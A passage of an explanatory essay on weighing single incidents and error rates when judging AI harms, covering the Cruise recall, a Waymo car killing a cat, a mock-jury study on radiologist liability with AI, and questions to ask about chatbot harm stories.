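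One crash couldn't show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, but it did expose a specific fault. A human driver had caused the initial collision, but the Cruise car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and followed its normal routine of moving out of traffic. Every car in the fleet had the same software, so Cruise recalled all 950. The company estimated that without the fix, a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range even with full data from the car.

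On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed Kit Kat, a cat who lived in a corner shop. Neighbors built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars. About 40 people had died in the city's traffic the year before, and few of those deaths got as much attention. The cat's death is almost no evidence about the safety of Waymo's cars, which have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

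A single case may still reveal a flaw. Waymo said the cat darted under its car as the car was pulling away. Later security footage showed a woman crouching beside the car to coax the cat out. A careful human driver who saw her would probably have waited, so the useful question for engineers is why the car didn't. People who dismissed the story as sentimental were right about the rate of harm but could have missed such a flaw.

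### Error rates in front of a jury

If jurors heard how often humans make the same mistake, would they blame an AI company less? No experiment seems to have tested that directly. The closest is a study in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025 by Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which the defendant was a doctor. Two groups of 652 and 682 people read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what people learned about an AI system that had read the same scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

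| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, when the AI had found the bleed, learning about its false alarms reduced the share of people who blamed the radiologist by 24 percentage points. In the cancer case, the same information made a difference of less than 6 points, which could easily be chance in groups of roughly 136 people. Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), suggests that people often assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to the doctor when they learn that it isn't.

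The 1 percent figure also shows how a rate can mislead a jury. It is the share of cleared scans that turn out to be abnormal, so it depends on how common bleeds are. If 1 percent of all patients had a bleed, a useless system that cleared every scan would have the same error rate. Participants may have concluded that the system was excellent and that the bleed it missed must therefore have been hard to see, but the figure didn't justify either conclusion.

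Applying these results to OpenAI would be risky. Participants learned how often the AI was wrong but not how often radiologists were, and nobody asked them to judge the AI's maker. The experiment does suggest that a statistic can change a verdict even when the facts of the case stay the same. If OpenAI's lawyers cite the miss rate for embolisms, the judge should make sure jurors understand which of Winters's complaints that rate applies to.

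Jurors also seem to care about how carefully someone worked. In a follow-up study that Penn State announced in March 2026, nearly 75 percent of mock jurors held a radiologist at fault for a mistake made after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and made the same mistake. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent might be whether it asked questions before answering.

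### Questions for the next case

A reader who comes across another story of harm or rescue by a chatbot could ask:

- Which model gave the advice, and can anyone still test it with the same messages?
- Is the whole conversation available, or did a lawyer or a company choose the extracts?
- What did the doctors, relatives or ambulance crew in the story advise, and who recorded it?
- Is there physical evidence that the advice led to the outcome, or did one simply follow the other?
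- How many people ask similar questions, and how many of them would have fallen ill or recovered anyway?
- Do competent clinicians often make this mistake, or hardly ever?
- Is the story evidence about blame for one injury, about a flaw that someone should fix, or about how risky the system is overall?
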